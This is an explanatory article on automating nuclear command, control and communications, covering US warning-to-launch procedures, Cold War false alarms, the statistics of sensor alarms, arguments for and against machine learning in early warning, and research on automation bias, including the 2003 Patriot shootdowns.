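# Automation of nuclear command, control and communications, and the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross

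## What nuclear command, control and communications do, and what automating them means

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the sensors, people, procedures, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, plan and decide on nuclear use, and send the order to its forces. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimate of some 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. The Pentagon is replacing many of the systems, which raises the question of what the new equipment's software should do.

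Machines have done part of the work of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for decades. The dispute is over which further steps from warning to launch a state may hand to machines, especially to software that learns from data. Participants in the published debate disagree about the steps just before the launch decision, but few want a machine to make that decision itself. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials. He wants AI throughout the system, above all in early warning, with the decision to fire kept for the president. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states under the Geneva Conventions, holds that states must never build AI decision-support tools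 into nuclear command-and-control systems. These tools give analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides.

### From warning to launch

NC3 has two aims. The weapons must always work when the leader orders their use, even during a nuclear attack, and they must never work without that order, whether through accident, theft or a disobedient crew. These aims conflict. Every lock and code that stops an unauthorised launch can also fail and block a real order, and a system that fires quickly leaves little time to catch a mistake. So a machine that speeds up an order may help with the first aim but harm the second.

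The US Department of Defense's 2020 handbook chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides nuclear command, control and communications into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management.

Monitoring begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine almost at once and pass the data to ground stations. The stations send it on to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts look for the same missiles later in their flight. The military wants both kinds of sensor because they work on different physical principles, so a fault or natural phenomenon that affects one is unlikely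 to affect the other. Officers then compare the sensor data with intelligence, check the automated displays by voice calls to the sensor sites, and judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. The commander of NORAD adds his own judgement to that assessment. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the present warning technology semi-automated.

Most planning takes place long before any crisis. Planners pick targets, model how each would respond to a nuclear explosion, and match weapons to them. Much of this is arithmetic. The Defense Department's measure of success, damage expectancy, is a product of four probabilities:

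damage expectancy = (weapon works) × (weapon survives until launch) × (weapon gets through defences) × (weapon does the required damage on arrival)

If each of these were 0.9 (an invented value), the result would be about 0.66. Planners may respond to a low figure by assigning a second weapon to the target. Lawyers review the resulting options against the laws of war. The options then go into a "black book", which an officer carries near the president in a briefcase called the "football". *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports from interviews with former officials that Strategic Command can also build a new option during a crisis. It can do this fairly quickly for a few weapons, but it would not have time to plan a strike with hundreds of weapons against entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers and planning teams must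 review the new plan too.

The president alone decides whether to launch a nuclear strike. If the warning looks serious, duty officers bring advisers and then more senior officials into an emergency conference, and the president joins when they judge it necessary. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect him immediately. The conference becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference" once he wants to discuss strike options. He may ask for advice or ignore it, and his advisers may be out of reach. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule him, according to a separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, though officers must refuse an illegal order.

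Force direction means getting the president's order to the crews. The president proves his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon command centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters, which includes the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. The crews check the message against codes in their own safes. Land-based missiles stand in squadrons of 50 under five two-person crews. Only two crews need to turn their keys to launch, and nobody can recall a missile once it has launched.

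Force management means tracking weapons and crews across many sites and keeping them ready. Aircraft stand by to take over if an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, and one type, the E-6B, can also launch the land-based missiles.

Other countries with nuclear weapons must have these functions in some form, but the systems that perform them differ with each state's forces and doctrine, and governments keep most of the details secret. Alice Saltini, a researcher on AI and nuclear decisions, writes in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) that open documents allow only an approximate understanding of the systems in the five states that the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain.

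### The time budget

A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. The table shows what has to happen in that time, with figures from the Congressional Research Service and Knight-Boyle.

| Event | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Flight of a long-range missile from Russian territory | about 30 minutes |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine nearer the US coast | about 15 minutes |
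| Satellites detect the launch | almost instantly |
| Radars confirm missiles in mid-flight | about 10 minutes after launch, depending on where it took place |
| The president considers the options and decides | less than 10 minutes |
| The Pentagon command centre sends the order | about 1 minute |
| Land-based missiles fire | as little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
| Submarine missiles are ready to fire | about 15 minutes after the order |

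These are outside estimates. Several of Knight-Boyle's timings come from a 2019 account by the analyst Bruce Blair, and nobody has run the whole sequence under a real attack. Subtracting ten minutes for the radars, one for the message and two for the launch from a thirty-minute flight leaves seventeen minutes. The lower figure of under ten allows for steps this subtraction omits, such as assessing the data, finding the president, connecting his advisers and explaining the options to him. With a fifteen-minute flight, the same subtraction would leave two minutes, though radars would probably detect a missile from nearby waters sooner. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

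The deadline comes from the option to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. American documents often call this launch under attack. Its purpose is to use the land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them in their silos, and to send the order while the command system still works. A president who gives up this option has far more time, provided he has a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea provide the surest second strike. They need about fifteen minutes to get ready, and a missile fired from close by can land sooner than that, but this hardly matters because the submarines are likely to survive the attack.

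Critics of launch on warning point to the false alarms of the Cold War and argue that a president who could not fire in haste would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that he can already wait, because no rule obliges him to fire when sensors report incoming missiles and US forces can ride out a first attack. They add that having both a prompt and a delayed option strengthens deterrence. Even if no rule obliges him to fire, the critics worry that a leader who has the option might use it when he is told that he is about to lose his missiles and has eight minutes to decide.

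For automation, how the minutes are divided matters more than how many there are. Detection takes moments and transmission about a minute, so speeding up either would give the president almost no extra time. Most of the time is spent between those steps, as people assess data, assemble a conference and weigh options. Using AI to give a leader more time to think therefore mostly means using it for assessment and decision support, and the ICRC wants to keep AI decision support out of nuclear command and control. A state could also gain the time without new software, by no longer planning to launch on warning.

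### Three kinds of software and four kinds of task

"Automation" here means a machine doing a task that a person used to do. The word covers very different machines, and Saltini wants to distinguish clearly between them because their risks differ.

The oldest kind of automation follows fixed rules. An engineer specifies in advance what the computer does with each input, such as sounding an alarm when a signal passes a certain strength. During the Cold War, both superpowers used such programs for missile targeting and guidance and for the logistics of launch orders. They also automated part of early warning to give officials more time to deliberate. These rules work well when inputs are predictable and badly in situations their writers did not foresee. But an engineer can read the rules afterwards to find out why an alarm went off.

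In machine learning, developers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing out its rules. With enough labelled satellite images, a program can learn to identify missile launchers, and people can measure its error rate on this narrow task. The method is harder to apply to nuclear warning because there are almost no real attacks to learn from. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) notes that developers would have to rely on synthetic data, so the program's skill would depend on how realistically that data represented a nuclear war.

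Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also a product of machine learning, but their uses are much broader. Developers train them on vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, and the trained models can summarise reports, answer questions and propose plans on nearly any subject. This breadth makes them attractive to a headquarters with more data than its staff can analyse. But they sometimes produce confident statements with no basis in their training data, and nobody can fully trace how a model with billions of adjustable numbers arrived at a given answer. Saltini judged them unfit for nuclear decision-making on these grounds in 2025. She also records that other experts see real advantages in using such methods to analyse data in real time, but at substantial risk.

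The software's purpose matters at least as much as its type. A system *informs* when it shows an officer the track of an object. It *recommends* when it ranks the possible responses. It *decides* when it selects a response without needing a person's agreement, and it *executes* when it carries out a choice already made, as a guidance computer does when it steers a missile to the target people gave it. A simple program close to the decision can be more dangerous than a sophisticated one far from it. For example, hardly anyone worries about a language model that drafts maintenance schedules for a bomber base, but people still worry about Perimeter, the Soviet Union's Cold War system for retaliating if the leadership was dead, four decades later.

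Deciding is fairly easy to distinguish from the other functions, at least in theory, but informing and recommending are harder to tell apart. Suppose that eight minutes before impact, a president's screen shows a "high confidence" warning that an attack is under way. Formally, the system has only informed him. But if his doctrine is to launch on warning and he cannot check the claim, a recommendation would seem to have added little or nothing.

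### What is publicly known of present use

There is little public evidence, and most of it is American. Saltini found in early 2025 that the United States was the most open of the five NPT nuclear powers, but that no official US source tied AI to a specific nuclear role. Her 2023 survey of the five found more interest than deployment. French official sources described AI as useful for processing warning information and evaluating courses of action, and British official sources described it as useful for combining sensor data and supporting planning. Chinese official sources named command and decision-making as a major area of interest. For Russia she had only non-official sources, which described AI as already in use for guarding sites and patrol routes and for day-to-day decision support, and as potentially useful for sending launch orders semi-automatically.

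The most direct recent assessment of the American position comes from Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote in 2024 about the risks and opportunities of AI in the nuclear chain of command. In June 2026 they told War on the Rocks that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was focusing on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, and had used AI for the first two in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp are well-informed outsiders, but there may be classified projects they don't know about, and priorities can change. Strategic Command has had a new commander since December 2025, and according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*, it is inviting companies and universities to bring it "innovative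 technologies" for NC3.

Three months later, Isabelle Williams sounded more alarmed. She wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Her examples come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they are weak evidence about nuclear systems themselves. Her claim is still compatible with Scharre and Depp's, because much of what she lists is adjacent to NC3 and feeds into it. For example, an intelligence report written with the help of AI can reach the president's conference even if the warning network contains no AI.

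The same is true of software for finding missiles before anyone fires them. Military planners call this "left of launch", because it comes before the launch on a timeline, and the term also covers sabotage, cyberattack and strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an openly polemical article of June 2026, describes a $200 million US Air Force contract with the firm Rhombus Power for an AI platform for "strategic decision making", a phrase that does not mention nuclear weapons. The article also cites a 2024 trade-press report that the firm tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Rhombus's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about, since a forecaster who predicts every day that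 there will be no attack is almost always right but misses any attack that comes. Officials of the firm have told Politico that their software once helped to calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

Tools like these can reduce the time a leader has to decide, even in a country that doesn't have them. A second strike depends on the enemy not finding the submarines and mobile launchers that would carry it out. John Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has described the widespread use of AI to detect and continuously monitor other states' nuclear forces as "especially destabilizing". In one scenario Saltini described, a state that no longer trusts its forces to survive a first attack may adopt launch on warning, which could leave its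 leader, too, with only minutes to decide.

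## Early warning and the problem of false alarms

If a leader plans to launch on warning, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Both superpowers had serious false alarms during the Cold War, and Russia had another in 1995. In two of the best-documented American cases, the sensors worked correctly and the error arose in the warning system's computers.

### How a warning is made

When a satellite detects a possible missile launch, computers compare its infrared light with that of earlier launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar light, so engineers have to choose how sensitive to make the system. A system that isn't sensitive enough may miss a real missile, while one that is too sensitive gives the staff more irrelevant detections than they can handle. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning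 System* that striking this balance was a continuing problem.

Radar then provides an independent check on the satellite's warning, a pairing of sensors the military calls "dual phenomenology". A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket engine gives no radar echo, and space debris that resembles a missile on radar has no burning engine. A second satellite of the same type would be a weaker check, since the same glint might cause a false alarm in both.

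People then assess the data in a series of conference calls. Hart and Goldwater counted the American calls held in the eighteen months to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | more senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
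| Missile attack conference | all senior officials, including the president | 0 |

Officers looked into a possible threat about every four days. They dismissed nearly all of these threats at the first stage, and the few that went further are the famous false alarms.

### From the moon to a Norwegian rocket

On 5 October 1960, four days after entering service, the radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD's headquarters. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force account, something crossed the lower of the radar's two beams twenty minutes before the upper one. A missile would have passed from one to the other much faster. The computers also predicted no points of impact, so the staff treated the alarm as false. In a more dramatic popular account, *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) writes that the signals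 indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The official history confirms the alarm level but doesn't mention this figure.

The Air Force had asked in 1957 for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but apparently nobody considered echoes from the moon. Partly to save money, the Air Force had also put off installing a tracking radar at Thule that was meant in part to reduce false alarms. Engineers soon stopped lunar echoes from reaching the computer. Then vehicles driving near the antennas set off alarms, and later orbiting satellites and their fragments did too. Each time, the engineers responded by writing a new rule or changing a procedure.

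At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast reported that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide who was on the conference call, recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar gave this report "with high confidence". The duty officer considered bringing in the defense secretary but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a rocket body falling out of orbit.

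A much bigger false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a test scenario had got into the live warning display and that the system had automatically sent it on to other command centres. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong because they had direct feeds from some of the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches or missiles. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

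Press reports blamed the false alarm at NORAD on someone loading the wrong training tape, and many accounts still do. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Staff were testing software on NORAD's working computers, and the test's simulated attack "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display. Engineers could never reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused the money.

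Accounts also differ about how far the alert went. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown denied in his memo that any nuclear forces raised their alert level. He had far better access to the records, but also an interest in reassuring the president. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that the other warning systems showed nothing. Kimball (2019) places this incident in June 1980 instead.

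At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews still started their engines because the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's display showed a different attack. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts' displays showed different things, so the officers soon concluded that the data were wrong.

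The cause was a faulty chip costing 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the lines, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, and NORAD could not see what it was sending out. Three days later its engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Afterwards NORAD removed the missile numbers from the test message and added a display of its outgoing messages. Under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers. GAO, Congress's audit office, later put the cost of the repairs and related changes at over $16 million.

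The Soviet Union's best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, a new satellite warning system. The computer reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had been far from sure, but had doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and had not trusted the new system. Ground radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed. The usual explanation is that the system misread sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as an example of what happens when a state relies on an immature or poorly tested system.

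Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war, but how much depended on him is disputed. He had no power to launch anything. His job was to report to officers who would have reported to others, and they might well have waited for radar confirmation. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that neither superpower would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source. Russia had an obvious motive to say so, and much of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov himself, years later. It seems right to claim only that, if he had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders might have spent several minutes facing a warning that a person had endorsed. Relations with Washington were terrible at the time, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

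On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway. It resembled a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket until they could tell that it was heading away from Russia. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier. The radar detected the rocket correctly, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crew. Accounts differ on how close Russia came to considering a response.

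### What an alarm is worth

The value of a second sensor is easier to see with numbers. The following ones are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. One day it sounds the alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the attack is real:

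chance of attack, given an alarm = (attack × detection) ÷ [(attack × detection) + (no attack × false alarm)]

= (0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ [(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.999999 × 0.00001)] ≈ 0.09

Even with this excellent sensor, only about 9 per cent of alarms indicate a real attack, because attacks are even rarer than false alarms.

If a second sensor of the same quality also sounds the alarm, and the two err independently, the chance of a real attack rises to about 99.99 per cent, because both give a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days. Requiring both to agree makes missing a real attack slightly more likely, because both detect one only 98 per cent of the time.

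A second sensor guards against false alarms much better if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the second sensor normally errs in 1 of 100,000 cases. If the same trained model processes the data from both sensors, and this makes the second err in 1 per cent of the cases where the first errs, joint false alarms become a thousand times more common than they would be with independent errors.

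| What sounds the alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | about 9% |
| Two independent sensors | about 99.99% |
| Two sensors, where the second errs in 1% of the first one's errors | about 91% |
| Two sensors, where the second errs in 10% of the first one's errors | about 50% |

NORAD had a similar problem without machine learning. Its satellites and radars were independent, but in 1980 the data from several radars went only to NORAD, which analysed them and sent the results to everyone else. A fault in NORAD's computers could therefore have produced the same false picture everywhere. It helped that officers in 1979 and 1980 also had direct feeds from the satellites and one of the radar systems. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a review of proposals written by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns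 on AI risks, mentions a similar safeguard for machine learning, in which several programs do the same task but learn from different data. This would help, though programs trained on different simulations may still share the assumptions of the people who wrote them.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If the daily chance of attack were one in a thousand, as a leader might believe during a grave crisis, the same single alarm would mean an attack about 99 per cent of the time, even though the sensor would be just as prone to false alarms. This is why the political mood matters. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension between the superpowers in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. They might have believed the same warning more quickly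 during the Cuban missile crisis.

### The case for machine learning

Warning systems collect more data than people can examine in a few minutes, and machine learning is good at sorting data. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared light of a suspected launch with many known examples, or detect when a sensor's readings are abnormal for that sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss.

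Such tools could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A program that is better at telling missiles from clouds can ignore more clouds without missing more missiles, so engineers face an easier trade-off when setting the system's sensitivity. Su and colleagues point out that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike also pushes states to automate. If a program sorted the signals in seconds, officers could spend the minutes saved checking the result.

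It is less clear that these tools would have prevented the incidents above. Better sorting might have identified the falling rocket body in October 1979 or the sunlight in 1983. A program that checked for unusual readings would probably have flagged the random twos of June 1980, but so would the simple error checks that NORAD added afterwards. Faster analysis also could not have eliminated all of the waiting, because some evidence came only with time. In October 1979, one sign that no missile was coming was that the expected time of impact had begun to pass.

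### The case against

The main objection, which Saltini raised, is the lack of real attacks to learn from. It applies less to single launches, because a program can learn what a rocket looks like from states' regular missile tests and satellite launches. The program depends wholly on simulations only for a large attack. The Future of Life Institute notes in its review that AI systems often fail in use even when developers have trained them on real data.

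The false alarm of November 1979 shows a problem with training warning software on simulated attacks. NORAD's screens were displaying a simulation designed to look like a Soviet attack, which might have perfectly matched such a program's training data. The alarm was exposed as false because satellites and radars had detected no attack, which officers could see without machine learning.

Distinguishing an attack from other launches is another problem. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The predicted impact area for one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a memo released through the National Security Archive, the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political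 and military context to judge what they mean. In 1995, the necessary context was in a Norwegian notice, and analysis of the radar data could not have supplied it.

Conditions also change after training. Thule's designers anticipated meteors but not the moon, and later engineers had to deal with many satellites. A learned program may cope better than fixed rules when a new object resembles old ones, but it may also classify something entirely new as the most similar kind of object in its training data. Engineers at Thule could write a rule to exclude the moon. A developer can retrain a learned program after an error, but Avin and Amadae (2019) point out in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that its behaviour is harder to inspect. It is therefore harder to be sure that retraining has fixed the error without introducing another.

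An enemy could also try to deceive the program. Avin and Amadae describe "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a trained model give the wrong answer, and knew of no robust defence in 2019. An attacker might use them to hide a real launch, and a third party might want to fake one. Altering the rocket engine heat that a satellite detects is surely harder than altering a digital photograph, and an attacker would have to know a good deal about a secret model. But peripheral systems, such as the satellites that relay images, may be less well protected than the core of the warning network. Hart and Goldwater raised an older form of this worry when they doubted whether officers busy tracing false data could deal with a real attack that came right after it.

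Finally, a program can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Older equipment can too, as the radar of October 1979 showed, but machine learning adds a subtle problem. Because a program needs many examples of both attacks and quiet days, developers might train it on a set in which half the examples are attacks. Unless they correct for this, its stated confidence will be calculated as if attacks were as common as quiet days. With the hypothetical sensor above, such a program would report a 99.999 per cent chance of attack when the right answer was 9 per cent. The error would come from the wrong base rate rather than a misread signal, and an officer with eight minutes left is unlikely to notice it, especially if he is used to relying on the program. Developers know how to make the correction, but they would need the true daily chance of an attack, which nobody knows.

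### What the incidents prove

Brown told Carter that the November 1979 false alarm was reassuring on the whole, because people could override the computer's mistakes. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about the false alarms of June 1980, and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in the National Security Archive's account. He argues that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the design of the whole organisation was at fault, and that the result might have been worse if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with the alarm.

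The record is too thin to show how likely a false alarm was to end in disaster. Nobody launched a weapon after any of the four threat assessment conferences, but even if each had carried a 50 per cent risk of disaster, there would still have been a 6 per cent chance of getting through all four. Nobody believes the risk was that high, and there is good reason not to, because the sensors detected no attack. But that reason rests on how the system worked, and the four safe outcomes add little to it. The cases are also a selected group. A false alarm that started a nuclear war would probably have left no historians to study it, and the known cases come mostly from one country that has declassified some of its records, over two unusually well-documented years.

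People as well as machines contributed to these false alarms. They ran tests on a live warning system in 1979, reproduced a fault on one in 1980 and lost a letter in 1995. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew followed the procedure for a threat assessment conference. A military response to a false alarm can also look like a threat to the other side. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind. An official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

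In 1979 and 1980, American officers could check a satellite feed that had not passed through the faulty computer, phone the people who ran the feed, and see that it contradicted the computer's warning. Petrov had much less information and had to rely on his sense of how a war would begin. If a single program merged all the feeds into one assessment, officers could still question it, but they might no longer see the kind of disagreement that alerted the Americans.

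## How people use machine advice under pressure

Nearly everyone in the debate wants a person to make the launch decision, but a president with full legal authority to approve a launch could still have no way to tell whether the warning in front of him was right. His control would be only formal, because software and a staff that relied on it would already have largely determined his decision.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this happens in air defence. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has studied automated missile batteries for more than 35 years. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody clearly defined it, and in his experience officials thought "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough. In an earlier Armed Forces Journal article, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he set a higher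 standard, which he called effective control. It requires operators to make the final decision to shoot, with enough information about the situation and enough expertise to understand it.

A leader can lose effective control in small steps. Software that sorts thousands of detections has to discard most of them, and nobody in the conference sees what it discarded. If the screen then shows "attack" above three strike options, people will probably discuss which option to choose, and waiting may not be one of them. If the assessment changes every few seconds, they will spend their time reacting to the latest version. A check also can't inform the decision if it takes ten minutes and the missiles land in eight.

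Presidents have always depended on human staff, who also filter and frame information, often in a hurry. But a president can ask an officer why he believes a report, and may know from experience how far to trust him.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, such as a false alarm. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example when it missed an attack.

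The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

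Making a machine more reliable can increase automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because people who check a machine that is almost always right rarely find a mistake.

### Two experiments with aircraft

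Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task that a junior soldier might do. Each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. For most of the aircraft, they then received advice and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either finished extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

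People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then recognise its limits as they learn more. But these rates include people who rightly accepted good advice, so they measure automation bias only indirectly. The estimate for people with the most background also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

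Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough to check the advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
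| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of doing so when the advice was wrong, adjusted for age, skill and other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the more useful measure of bias, because the second row's percentages appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including rounds when the advice was right. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

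The last row is harder to interpret. The number of rounds counted is about what one would expect if the researchers included those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed may therefore count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

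The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they can't prove it. Background in AI had no significant effect once they separated cadets from the public, which gives some reason for caution about that explanation. The difference might come from military training, from the kind of person West Point admits, or from the three years between the surveys, in which chatbots became common. Encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a well-tested source, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources.

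### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many more objects can be mistaken for missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

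On the night of 22 March, a crew in Kuwait saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The object was actually a British Tornado jet returning to base. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not respond to an electronic identification signal, so they fired.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators couldn't see the wider air picture. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the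 system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

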